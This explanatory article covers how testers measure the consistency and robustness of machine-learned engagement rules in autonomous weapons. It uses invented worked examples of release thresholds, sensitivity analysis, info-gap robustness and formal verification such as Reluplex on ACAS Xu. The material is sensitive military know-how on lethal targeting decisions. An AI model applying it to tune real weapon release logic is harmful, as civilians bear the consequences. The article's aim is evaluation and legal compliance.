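# Testing the reliability and consistency of machine-learned engagement rules in autonomous weapon systems

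## What a learned engagement rule is and what consistency means

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target means to use force against it. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop the attack, as long as the weapon can attack without further input.

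The definition of an autonomous weapon system remains in dispute. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) find the directive's wording too broad for most purposes because it covers landmines and missile interceptors. They find a stricter definition, which requires that a system can change its own internal states, too far from ordinary usage. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that diplomats at the United Nations argued in 2025 over whether "identify" belongs beside "select and engage". The description the diplomats adopted in September 2026 covers only lethal systems.

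The directive's wording does not require artificial intelligence. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), 2026) counts mines and the guns that ships fire at incoming missiles among autonomous weapons, and some of these are technically crude. They often differ from a recent drone in their engagement rule, which is the mapping from what a system senses, or is told, to an output such as release, hold or refer to a human. Engagement rules are different from an army's "rules of engagement", which are orders to its forces. A learned rule is an engagement rule whose parameters a computer fitted to data, whereas a person wrote down the parameters of older rules. Testers want a learned rule's output to stay the same when the input changes trivially, and to change when a fact relevant to whether the attack is lawful changes.

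### From sensor data to an output

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to strike. In this example, a commander sends one over a few square kilometres of farmland for thirty minutes to attack mobile missile launchers. The figures are invented, and real designs may merge or reorder the steps.

An infrared camera delivers a grid of brightness values, one for each pixel, many times a second. Detection software searches each grid for patches that might be an object and draws a box around each one. An object that the detector misses gets no further, however good the rest of the software is. For every box, a classifier then produces a number for each class it knows, perhaps 0.91 for "launcher", 0.06 for "truck" and 0.03 for "bus". (Software that detects and classifies objects in this way goes by the name of automatic target recognition.) Tracking software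 links the boxes from one image to the next, so that the launcher at second ten counts as the same launcher as at second one, with a position, a speed and a heading. Finally the system boils the track down to a single score *s*, say the average of the "launcher" numbers over two seconds, and compares it with two thresholds:

- release if *s* ≥ 0.95
- refer to a human if 0.70 ≤ *s* < 0.95
- hold if *s* < 0.70

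A score of 0.96 does not necessarily mean that 96 out of 100 objects with that score are launchers. Testers can find out how often that score is right only by checking it against objects they have already identified.

The thresholds also matter a good deal for consistency, because a small change in the score can change the output. Suppose a passing cloud lowers *s* by 0.02. If the score falls from 0.60 to 0.58, the munition holds as before. If it falls from 0.96 to 0.94, the output changes from release to referral. Two rules whose scores vary equally can therefore differ widely in how often their outputs change, depending on how many of the objects they evaluate score close to a threshold.

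The US directive requires something similar to holding or referring when a system cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. The system must then end the engagement or obtain more input from the operator.

The same chain of software can also end in a recommendation on a screen. The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may still find, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator and time the shot. An order to attack any tank of a certain model does not make a weapon semi-autonomous, because a type of target is not a specific group. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, the chair of the UN expert group read the 2026 description in much the same way, saying it covers a weapon when people name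 a class of targets and the system determines which members to engage. So the munition over the farmland is autonomous, even though its commander chose launchers as the type of target.

### Rules that people write and rules that training produces

A hand-written rule for a ship's gun might have it fire if a radar contact comes within two kilometres, closes at more than 300 metres per second, heads for the ship and sends no friendly identification signal. Anyone who reads the rule can tell that it excludes firing at a contact closing at 299 metres per second, and that the object's colour plays no part. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, point to the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition of the late 1980s that homes in on radars, as an early autonomous weapon whose simple tracking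 functions behave predictably. A readable rule still needs testing, because radars misjudge speeds, and the directive lists malfunctions, coding errors and decoys among the causes of failure.

People can learn much less about a learned rule by reading it. Engineers collect labeled images, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, often millions of them, until the model's answers mostly match the labels. The result is a long list of numbers, with no readable statement that a launcher has a tube and four axles. The model may respond to the tube, but it may also respond to the ruts that heavy vehicles leave in mud, or to some feature of the season in which most of the launcher pictures were taken. Engineers can inspect the data and the training procedure, and mathematical analysis can recover part of what the rule depends on, but people mostly learn what the rule does by giving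 it inputs and looking at the outputs.

This matters more because learned models can fail where people don't expect them to. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call this brittleness. Performance often drops fast in settings outside the training data, and differences that a human would think irrelevant can trigger the drop. In one of their scenarios, a targeting model trained on forest scenes misidentifies vehicles in a desert. In another, developers train a model on many kinds of terrain but validate it only in temperate Europe, adjusting it each time it does badly there. The adjustments fit the model to Europe, and it may then do worse in the tropics even though the training data included tropical scenes.

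Many designs could combine hand-written and learned rules by applying a hand-written threshold to a learned score. A reviewer can then read in the munition's software that the threshold is 0.95 and still not know why a particular farm truck scored 0.96.

Anyone who relies on a test of a learned rule also assumes that the rule will not change afterwards. The ICRC is particularly concerned about weapons in which machine learning changes how they function after activation, because users then cannot understand or predict the output. Lundgren and Wood think that systems that learn in real time almost certainly cannot undergo the testing required for lawful fielding. This objection does not apply to a rule whose parameters engineers freeze before testing, at least until someone retrains it.

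### How much is public

Very little is public about learned rules that decide on release in fielded weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 military systems with publicly documented AI or uncrewed capabilities, and mark 14 of them as deployed. The list gives each system's developer, country, broad use and status, but does not establish that a learned rule releases the weapon in any of them. They write only that the Russian Lancet, a loitering munition widely used in Ukraine, "reportedly" has AI-based autonomous targeting. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how far humans took part in individual attacks. The uses that the ICRC describes as typical are mostly against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and under real-time supervision, and a hand-written target profile can handle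 much of the task in such settings.

Most of the published evidence therefore concerns either recognition (whether the software labels the vehicle correctly) or decision support (what the software advises a person to do). Both bear on release decisions only indirectly. For example, a recognition experiment might count how often the top label changes as the image gets noisier. If the label changes from "launcher" to "bus" and stays there, the munition's output will very likely change too. A change that lasts for one image may do no harm, because the tracker averages over many. The score can also fall from 0.96 to 0.94, crossing the release threshold, while the label stays the same. The experiment then records no change even though the weapon's decision has changed. Results on labels can thus overstate or understate the consistency of releases, and nobody can tell which without examining the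 rest of the chain.

### Five properties that tests can measure

The UN negotiating text once included the terms "reliability" and "predictability". The version that states adopted in September 2026 dropped them, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Testers need narrower definitions than diplomats do, because a system can have one of the properties below and lack another.

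Reliability is the probability that the system performs as required, under stated conditions, over a stated number of uses. If the munition does what its specification requires on 97 of every 100 flights over dry farmland in daylight, its reliability in those conditions is 0.97 for a single flight. For ten flights in a row it is 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74, provided that failures on different flights are independent. Neither figure can be assumed to hold in other conditions, such as over snow.

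An engagement rule is consistent if it gives the same output for inputs that do not differ in any way that should matter. For example, a rule is inconsistent if the munition releases when it detects a launcher but would hold one second later, when a cloud has dimmed the launcher slightly and nothing else has changed. Measuring pixels cannot settle which differences should matter, so somebody has to decide that before the test begins.

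A rule is robust if its performance stays acceptable under a stated set of perturbations. A perturbation is a defined change to the input, such as sensor noise, a shift of viewing angle or a reworded report. The changes may be random, or an adversary may choose them. A rule can be robust to some perturbations and not others. For example, a classifier may stay accurate in fog but lose its accuracy when the enemy paints stripes on the launcher.

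Robustness differs from consistency because a classifier's accuracy can stay the same under new conditions while its labels for individual images change. Suppose a classifier with two labels gets 95 of 100 clean images right, and also 95 of the same images with fog added. Its accuracy is 95% in both cases, but if the five errors in fog fall on different images from the five errors in clear air, its label changes on ten of the 100 images.

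Sensitivity is how much the output changes for a given change in one or more inputs. If a launcher's engine warms by five degrees and the score rises by 0.04, the sensitivity of the score to engine temperature is 0.008 per degree, at least around that point. High sensitivity can be a fault or what the designers want, depending on the input. For example, a rule should respond strongly to a red cross on the roof of a vehicle and hardly at all to the time of day.

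The last property, stability under retraining, concerns the training process more than any single rule. It is how far the outputs stay the same when engineers retrain the rule on slightly different data or with another random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements in training, such as the order of the images). Two copies of the munition's rule may be equally accurate overall, and each may be perfectly consistent on its own, yet one may release on a launcher under camouflage netting while the other holds. In that case, a test report on the first copy is poor evidence about the second.

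### Consistency is not correctness

A rule that always releases is perfectly consistent. Its output stays the same despite changes in noise, fog, paint or camera angle, but it also stays the same when a school bus arrives. A rule that always holds is just as consistent and harms nobody, but it is useless as a weapon. The directive expressly rules out achieving a good safety record this way, saying that minimizing failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". A high consistency figure alone cannot distinguish either rule from a good one, so testers also need pairs of inputs for which the right output differs.

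A tester can learn more from inconsistency. If two inputs differ only in ways that shouldn't matter, the rule should give the same output for both. When it releases on one and holds on the other, at least one output is wrong, and the tester can conclude this without knowing which. Metamorphic tests use this principle. They compare the outputs for two related inputs, so they work even when nobody can say what the correct output for either is. The inference is somewhat weaker when the rule can also refer cases to a human. In a doubtful case, both "hold" and "refer to a human" may be acceptable, so a rule that switches between them may not have made a mistake.

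The standard for a correct output comes largely from international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its duties matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives, which the ICRC separates from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians. For example, the US manual requires confirmation that the object of attack is the intended target, according to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*.

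These duties bind people. In the ICRC's view, those who plan, decide upon or carry out an attack must determine for themselves that it is lawful, and cannot delegate this to a machine process. Because users of an autonomous weapon do not know which object it will strike or when, they must assess beforehand every strike it could make, over the whole area and for as long as it is active. For the commander of the munition, that means every vehicle that might cross the farmland in thirty minutes. The commander cannot make this assessment if a passing cloud can change the rule's output. If the rule makes the munition strike buses as consistently as launchers, the assessment is easy, but the commander must not launch the munition when a bus might come by.

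## Measuring how much the output depends on each input

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how changes in a model's inputs change its output. *Good practice in sensitivity analysis for metrology* (Venton and Wright, 2024), a report from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, distinguishes it from uncertainty evaluation, which can estimate how much an output varies without tracing the variation to particular inputs. Most methods of sensitivity analysis require only that a tester can feed inputs to the rule and observe the output, so they work on learned rules that nobody can read. Each set of inputs requires a model run, and the number of runs a method needs largely determines whether it is practical.

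The following rule is invented and describes no real weapon:

*s* = 4*c* + 1.5*q* − 3*r* − 2.9, release if *s* ≥ 0, otherwise hold

Here *c* is identification confidence, *q* is track quality and *r* is estimated civilian presence, each from 0 to 1. The weights 4, 1.5 and −3 are examples of what training might produce. A real learned rule would have far more weights and would rarely be a weighted sum, but this one is simple enough to check each method's answer by hand. If the munition detects a vehicle with *c* = 0.90, *q* = 0.80 and *r* = 0.40, the score is 3.6 + 1.2 − 1.2 − 2.9 = 0.7, and the output is release.

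### One input at a time

The simplest method changes one input and leaves the others alone. The tester picks a central case and a high and a low value for each input, and calculates:

sensitivity to input *i* = (output at high value − output at low value) / (high value − low value)

This takes two runs per input, or six for the invented rule. The tester can also find how far each input must change on its own to alter the decision. For the invented rule, *c* must fall by 0.175 (because 4 × 0.175 = 0.7), *q* must fall by 0.467, or *r* must rise by 0.233.

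These figures overstate how much input error the rule can tolerate. Suppose the requirement is that an error of 0.10 in the inputs must not alter the output. The tester moves each input separately up and down by 0.10, the lowest score in the six runs is 0.3, and the rule passes. But if *c* and *q* are both 0.10 lower and *r* is 0.10 higher, the score is −0.15 and the output is hold. Errors of about 0.082 in all three inputs, in these directions, are enough to change the output, because 0.7 / (4 + 1.5 + 3) ≈ 0.082. The three inputs share a single margin of 0.7, but each one-at-a-time test treats the whole margin as available for one input. Real disturbances seldom affect only one input. Dust, for example, can make a vehicle harder to identify and harder to track at the same time.

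The method remains popular, and 34% of the highly cited papers in a survey that Venton and Wright discuss used it. Saltelli (2016) objects that for a model with ten inputs, the method leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. If the central case lies in the middle of every input's range, all the tested points lie inside the largest ball that fits in the cube of possible combinations. This ball fills about 52% of the cube with three inputs, but only 0.25% with ten. The method explores even less than this, since the tester tries only a few points inside the ball.

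A full factorial design avoids the problem by testing every combination of high and low values. The invented rule takes eight runs, and only one of them (low *c*, low *q*, high *r*) changes the output. The number of runs doubles with each added input, reaching 1,024 for ten inputs and more than a million for twenty.

### Gradients and the decision margin

The gradient at a point is the list of the score's slopes there, one for each input. For the invented rule, it is (4, 1.5, −3) everywhere. A tester can estimate the slopes by changing one input at a time by a small amount, which takes one run at the point itself and one more per input. If the rule is a neural network and the tester has access to its parameters, backpropagation (the procedure that also computes slopes during training) gives all the slopes with about as much computation as a few runs, no matter how many inputs there are.

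The gradient leads directly to the decision margin, which is the size of the smallest input change that alters the output. If the tester measures size as ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the shortest way to the threshold runs along the gradient:

decision margin = 0.7 / √(4² + 1.5² + 3²) ≈ 0.134

At the nearest point where the score reaches zero, *c* is lower by 0.103, *q* is lower by 0.039 and *r* is higher by 0.077. The margin depends on how distance is measured. It is 0.082 when measured by the largest change in any one input, and 0.175 when measured by the sum of the changes, which is the same as the margin for *c* alone. Readers therefore learn very little from a margin if the test report doesn't name the distance used.

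For a curved rule, this calculation gives only an estimate, because the slopes can change before the score reaches zero. A certified radius, by contrast, is backed by a proof or a statistical guarantee that no change within it alters the output. The tester also needs to see the score, because the decision itself is a step function, whose slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. A tester who sees only "release" or "hold" therefore cannot use the gradient to tell whether the threshold is close.

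### Morris screening

A slope at one point may not hold elsewhere. Morris (1991), in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, proposed repeating one-at-a-time changes from many starting points. The tester divides each input's range into a few levels, picks a random starting point and then changes one input after another by a fixed step Δ, without going back to the start. The path is a trajectory, and each step along it gives an elementary effect:

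*EEᵢ* = (output after the step − output before it) / Δ

Δ is negative if the input falls. μ is the mean of an input's elementary effects over all trajectories. Since positive and negative effects can cancel, later users also compute μ\*, the mean of the absolute values. The standard deviation σ shows how much an input's effect depends on the point at which the tester changes it.

Running *R* trajectories over *d* inputs requires *R*(*d* + 1) runs. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026), which examines a simulator of human physiology, uses 20 trajectories over seven inputs, or 160 runs for each setting, with steps of two-thirds of an input's range. It ignores any step if the run before or after it carries a warning flag. A weapon tester who did the same could discard the failures worth finding.

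According to *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014), the results sort inputs into three groups: those with negligible effects, those with large linear effects and no interactions, and those with large effects that are non-linear or involve interactions. Inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of another. By the rule of thumb in *Time-varying sensitivity analysis for mixing in chaotic flows* (2025), the output is almost linear in an input if its σ is at most a tenth of its μ\*. If σ is at least as large as μ\*, there are interactions or the effect changes direction.

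For the score of the invented rule, every elementary effect of *c* is exactly 4, so σ is zero. Now suppose the output is the decision, with release counted as 1 and hold as 0, and each input has four levels and a step of two-thirds. The decision then changes on 14 of the 32 possible steps in *c*. The elementary effect is 1.5 for those steps and 0 for the rest, so μ\* is about 0.66 and σ about 0.74. By the rule of thumb, merely switching from the score to the decision moves *c* from the most harmless category to the most complicated.

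Large steps can also miss a narrow band of values in which a rule releases. A step of two-thirds of the range can pass over the whole band, and the rule outputs "hold" both before and after the step. Morris screening is good at finding inputs that the tester can safely ignore on average, but much worse at finding small pockets of bad behaviour.

### Sobol indices

Sobol indices express sensitivity as shares of the output's variance. All the inputs vary at once, following probability distributions that the tester has chosen. The first-order index of input *i* is:

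*Sᵢ* = V(E[*Y* | *Xᵢ*]) / V(*Y*)

To get the numerator, fix input *Xᵢ* at one value and average the output *Y* over all the other inputs. Do this for every value of *Xᵢ* and take the variance of the averages. Dividing by the total variance of *Y* gives the share that the input explains by itself. The total index also includes every interaction in which the input takes part:

*STᵢ* = 1 − V(E[*Y* | all inputs except *Xᵢ*]) / V(*Y*)

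If *c*, *q* and *r* are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, each has a variance of 1/12, and the variance of the score is (16 + 2.25 + 9) / 12, or about 2.27. Therefore *c* accounts for about 59% of the variance, *q* for about 8% and *r* for about 33%. The score has no interactions, because one more unit of *c* adds 4 to it whatever the other inputs are.

When a rule can't be solved on paper, the tester has to estimate the indices from random samples. The standard procedure takes *M*(*d* + 2) runs, where *M* is the sample size and *d* is the number of inputs. With *M* = 1,000, that is 5,000 runs for three inputs and 12,000 for ten. In Venton and Wright's example, an electrocardiogram model with 14 inputs, the estimates settle only above a sample size of about 700. Below that, estimates can be negative or greater than 1. Some analysts read these as 0 or 1, but Venton and Wright advise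 against this because an analyst can't tell from an unsettled estimate where it will end up.

Another check takes less computation and can identify inputs that hardly matter. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) describes bounds on the total Sobol index that use averages of slopes. For independent uniform inputs, an upper bound is the average squared slope divided by the product of π² and the output variance. For the invented rule's score, the bounds are 71%, 10% and 40%, somewhat above the true shares. If an input's bound is close to zero, the tester can drop that input. The bound doesn't work for the decision, because a step function has no useful slopes.

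Two limitations are important for engagement rules. The first is that the shares depend on the input distributions as much as on the rule. If earlier software passes on only objects with *c* between 0.85 and 0.95, the share of *c* in the score drops from 59% to about 1% and the share of *r* rises to 79%, even though the rule is unchanged.

A variance share also has no sign. Changing −3*r* to +3*r* means that more civilians make release more likely, but the shares are still 59%, 8% and 33%. Morris's μ\* has the same defect, while his original μ would change from −3 to +3. A tester who reports only Sobol indices could therefore report the same results for a rule that makes release less likely as civilian numbers rise and one that makes it more likely.

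### From the score to the decision

In *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021) consider a river behind a dyke and treat which inputs influence the water level and which influence whether there is a flood as separate questions. An engagement rule's score corresponds to the water level, and release to the flood. The two questions have different answers even for a rule as simple as the invented one.

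| Share of variance, independent uniform inputs | *c* | *q* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 59% | 8% | 33% |
| Decision, each input by itself | 29% | 4% | 17% |
| Decision, including interactions | 78% | 30% | 64% |

The rule outputs release for about 15% of all input combinations. The three inputs individually explain only half of the variance in the decision, and interactions between them explain the rest. (The last row adds up to more than 100% because each interaction counts once for every input involved.) The threshold creates these interactions. At *c* = 0.3 the output is hold whatever the values of *q* and *r*, so civilian presence has no effect, but at *c* = 0.9 it can decide the output. Looking only at the score would understate the importance of track quality, which accounts for 8% of the variance in the score but plays a part in 30% of the variance in the decision.

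Il Idrissi and colleagues find a similar pattern for the sum of three independent, normally distributed inputs, where interactions grow as the event becomes either very rare or nearly certain. Release is a rare event for a weapon that releases on only a few of the many objects it detects, so the gap between the score's shares and the decision's shares could well be wider for a fielded rule than for the invented one.

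Sampling the whole input space also finds cases that tests around one vehicle would miss. With *c* and *q* both at 1, the invented rule releases even at an estimated civilian presence of 0.86. A lawyer may find that intolerable, but sensitivity indices would not flag it as an error.

### The Aegis project

Little is public about sensitivity analysis of the software that controls real weapons. One exception concerns Aegis, the US Navy's ship-based system for air and missile defence. Inknowvation's *Automated Factor-Based Sensitivity Analysis Phase II*, a third-party copy of a federal small-business award record, shows that the Missile Defense Agency awarded Agile Decision Sciences, a company in Huntsville, Alabama, $149,949 for a first phase that ended in June 2021 and $1,436,546 for a second phase from February 2022 to February 2024.

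The company's task was to study the Figure of Merit algorithm in the Aegis weapon control system, which helps predict intercepts of ballistic missiles and coordinate ships before launch. The record does not describe this algorithm as machine-learned. The project uses a neural network to analyse it.

The record describes two kinds of behaviour that take a lot of computation to find: performance "roll-offs" and discontinuities. If performance declines gradually as a missile's speed rises, for example, an analyst can run a few widely spaced cases and estimate the results in between. This does not work if performance jumps, because two runs may both look fine even though performance drops in a narrow range between them. Near a jump, a tiny input error can also change the output, even if the average sensitivity is low. Finding jumps takes many closely spaced runs, and the existing simulator was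 slow because it relied on Monte Carlo methods, which repeat a scenario many times with random variations.

The company therefore trained a neural network to imitate an unclassified version of the simulator. It reports that in the first phase the network calculated 15 sets of simulation values for every one that the simulator produced, which the company describes as a gain of about 1,600%, while keeping "over 97% accuracy". The record dates from September 2022, well before the second phase ended, and does not list any sensitive inputs or give an example of a discontinuity.

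It also doesn't explain what the 97% measures. This matters because neural networks tend to smooth over jumps, so the errors in the remaining 3% could lie mostly along the discontinuities that the project set out to find. Venton and Wright make the related point that analyzing any substitute model reveals the sensitivity of the substitute, and is only as good as the substitute's fit to the original. Inknowvation also lists a parallel award to a company called Numerica, which proposed to run the algorithm itself and concentrate the runs where they would reveal most, to find performance boundaries and possible bugs.

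Agile Decision Sciences also proposed "Coordination-without-Communication". If two ships run identical neural networks and observe the same attack from different positions, each could infer what the other will do without exchanging messages. This works only if similar inputs produce similar outputs, because the two ships will never have quite the same inputs. If their inputs fall on opposite sides of a discontinuity, each ship will predict the other's action wrongly, and both might fire at one missile and leave another alone.

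### How wrong can the estimates be?

The methods described so far require someone to specify how far the inputs vary. Info-gap analysis instead starts from a requirement and looks for the largest uncertainty at which that requirement is still met. *WEI-WUV for Assessing Force Effectiveness* (Ben-Haim, 2018) applies it to a formula with a long history in the US Army. The formula scores a whole force by multiplying the number of weapons of each type by coefficients that experts have chosen, then adding up the results.

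Ben-Haim compares three forces with different tanks, attack helicopters and anti-tank missiles. An "innovative" force scores about 140,000, a "standard" one 122,000 and a "conservative" one 103,000. Critics say the coefficients are subjective and that a simple sum leaves out how weapons work together. Ben-Haim accepts both criticisms and calculates how large the errors could be before the ranking changes.

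He lets every coefficient be wrong by up to a fraction *h* of its value, without assuming any upper limit on *h*. For each *h* there is a worst case, the combination of errors that most reduces the lead of one force over another. The robustness is then:

*ĥ*(δ) = the largest *h* at which the worst-case lead is still at least δ

where δ is the lead that the planner requires. If the planner requires only that the leading force stays ahead, so that δ = 0, each of the three pairwise rankings survives errors of up to about 22% in all the coefficients. Ben-Haim also considers an unknown term missing from the formula. The innovative force stays ahead of the conservative one provided that this term is less than about 15% of their average score. The other two comparisons tolerate only 8.6% and 6.9%. Ordinary sensitivity analysis rarely deals with errors of this second kind, in which the formula itself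 has the wrong shape.

The same method works on the invented engagement rule. If every input may be wrong by up to *h* in the worst direction, the worst score is 0.7 − 8.5*h*. This stays at or above zero up to *h* ≈ 0.082, which is the decision margin measured by the largest single change. If the tester requires a score of at least 0.2, the robustness falls to 0.059. If the tester requires 0.7, the score the rule calculated, the robustness is zero. Ben-Haim emphasises this because it means that a best estimate has no robustness to error in the data behind it. If the weights are uncertain too and the constant stays fixed at 2.9, the decision is still to release with errors of up to about 12% in all three weights.

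These percentages are not probabilities, so somebody still has to judge whether errors of 22% are plausible. Ben-Haim's last example shows how easily that judgement can go wrong. He supposes that experts disagree by about 25% over every coefficient, and concludes that a planner might confidently accept the ranking of the innovative force above the conservative one. But a ranking that holds only for errors of up to 22% can reverse within that 25% range. Ben-Haim seems to have scaled by the disagreement twice, first when defining the robustness and again when deciding how much was enough.

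### Inputs that move together

The Sobol shares above assume that the inputs are independent. In practice, a crowded street may both raise *r* and lower *c*, because people and vehicles hide parts of the target. If the correlation between the two is −0.5, the variance of the invented score grows by 44%. About 31% of the new total then comes from *c* and *r* moving together and cannot be assigned to either input alone.

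*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss, 2017) examines a remedy from game theory. The analyst adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order, records how much more of the variance each one explains when added, and averages over the orders. The resulting Shapley effects are never negative and add up to 100%. In the example, if *c* and *r* are linearly related and *q* is independent of both, the effects are about 54% for *c*, 6% for *q* and 40% for *r*.

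This takes a lot of computation because there are so many possible orders of the inputs. For *d* inputs, the direct method of Il Idrissi and colleagues needs a number of runs proportional to *d*!(*d* − 1), multiplied by the sample sizes. That factor is 12 for three inputs and about 33 million for ten. They also offer versions that reduce the computation by trying only some of the orders or reusing existing data.

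For engagement rules, Shapley effects have a worse problem than the computation they require, which is that they can credit an input the rule doesn't use. If *r* is removed from the invented rule, leaving 4*c* + 1.5*q* and a constant, civilian presence still receives a Shapley effect of about 11% on the score, because knowing *r* helps to predict *c*. A reviewer could easily take this as evidence that the rule responds to civilians. Changing *r* while holding *c* and *q* fixed would show that it doesn't. One-at-a-time testing, despite its faults, is therefore the better method for finding out whether a rule uses a particular input.

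### Images and the choice of distance

The inputs *c*, *q* and *r* are outputs of other software, which starts from an image. A million-pixel image has a million inputs. Morris screening with 20 trajectories would take about 20 million runs, and Sobol indices with a sample size of 1,000 would take about a billion. At a thousand images per second, the Sobol calculation would take nearly twelve days, which is slow but feasible. Varying the pixels independently is a more basic problem, because it produces random noise, and the indices would then describe how the rule responds to images that no camera would produce.

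Testers can avoid this by varying a few properties of the image, such as brightness or viewing angle. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025) uses Sobol indices to study image networks under several alterations at once, and *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos* (2025) computes the indices from a substitute model that takes less computation to run. However, the analysis covers only the properties that testers choose to vary. If the rule has learned to recognise launchers by their ruts in the mud, varying brightness and angle won't measure how much the output depends on the ruts.

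Sobol' indices can be estimated for larger numbers of variables, with some loss of precision. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) estimates indices for the 10,696 weights of a neural network and classifies 209 of them as relevant, but notes that statistical noise still affects the indices it keeps. Gradients are easy to compute for millions of pixels, but each is valid only near one image.

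A decision margin for images also needs a measure of distance, and the usual measures match real disturbances poorly. In an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, brightening every pixel by 0.01 is barely visible but moves the image a Euclidean distance of 10. Turning a patch of 10 by 10 pixels from black to white moves it the same distance, and a patch of that size could hold a protective emblem. The output should stay the same in the first case and may have to change in the second, but no threshold on Euclidean distance can separate the two.

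A similar problem arises with only three inputs, because the Euclidean margin of 0.134 treats an error of 0.1 in identification confidence as equal to an error of 0.1 in civilian presence. Venton and Wright warn that sensitivity coefficients mean little until one knows how much each input varies, and that the size of a test perturbation can be fairly arbitrary, so testers should state it. One solution is to measure each change in units of that input's typical error.

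Suppose that the typical errors (standard deviations) are 0.02 for *c*, 0.05 for *q* and 0.15 for *r*, which has the largest because counting people from the air is difficult. The decision about the vehicle in the example is then most vulnerable to errors in *r*, because a rise of 0.233 would change it, and that is only about one and a half times the typical error. *c* had looked like the weak point because a fall of only 0.175 would change the decision, but that is almost nine times its typical error. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, there is about a 6.5% chance that they turn this release into a hold, nearly all of it due to the estimate of civilians. These error figures are invented, like the rule. For a real weapon, somebody would have to measure them, for instance by recording how a recognition system's confidence changes as radar images get noisier.

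## Proving that small input changes cannot alter the output

A decision margin calculated from a neural network's gradient is only an estimate. To be certain, a tester needs a proof that no change below a stated size alters the output. The usual property to prove is local robustness. A rule *f* is locally robust at an input *x*, up to a distance ε, if:

for every *x′* with ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε, *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*)

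Here ‖*x′* − *x*‖ is the distance between the two inputs and *f*(*x*) is the output, such as release or hold. A proof of the statement for some ε makes that ε a certified radius. Many proofs measure distance by the largest change in any single input value. With ε = 2/255, for example, every pixel may get brighter or darker by up to two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

Sampling can disprove local robustness by finding one counterexample, but it cannot prove it. The vehicle in the invented example has *c* = 0.90, *q* = 0.80 and *r* = 0.40. If each input can change by up to 0.085, the rule is not locally robust, because errors of just over 0.082 in the worst directions change the output from release to hold. But only about one in 47,000 of the inputs within this range produces hold, because all three errors must be close to their worst values at once. A tester who tries 1,000 of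 these inputs at random has a 98% chance of seeing only release.

### Exact verification

A proof has to cover every input within range at once. This is easy for a weighted sum, because a tester can calculate its worst case directly. Neural networks are harder because they pass weighted sums through non-linear functions. The ReLU, a very common one, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero.

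If a tester knew for every ReLU whether its input was positive or negative, the network would reduce to a weighted sum. Linear programming, a standard technique for weighted sums under constraints, could then determine whether any input within ε leads to a different output. An exact verifier has to rule out such an input for every combination of positive and negative signs. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

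Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. In practice, their algorithm skips most of the combinations. It starts with values for which some ReLUs' outputs may not follow from their inputs, and corrects these ReLUs one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its positive and negative cases only after correcting it several times. As the search narrows the range of each value, many ReLUs are left with only one possible case. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

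### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tried the algorithm on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Like an engagement rule, the system turns sensor data into one of a few outputs: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers first stored its decision rule as a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They then replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

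The researchers wrote down ten properties to check. These are some of the results:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, never advise "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
| If it is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | Counterexamples in 35 networks |
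| If the vertical separation is large, never advise a strong turn | No answer in time for the one network checked |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", advise "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample in the one network checked |

The 41 proofs about distant aircraft took about four and a half days of computing. The counterexamples in 35 networks came from a problem with the property. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, which Katz and colleagues report is acceptable. The counterexample after "weak left" exposed a real fault, because the network did not match the table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, but they could not have produced the proofs, because even the 1.5 million simulated encounters used in earlier certification work leave gaps between the cases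 tried.

Katz and colleagues also tested one network's local robustness at five input points. For one of them, the algorithm found a counterexample for ε = 0.05 in 24 seconds and proved robustness for ε = 0.025 in about ten minutes. For another, it proved robustness for ε = 0.01 in six seconds and for ε = 0.1 in four hours.

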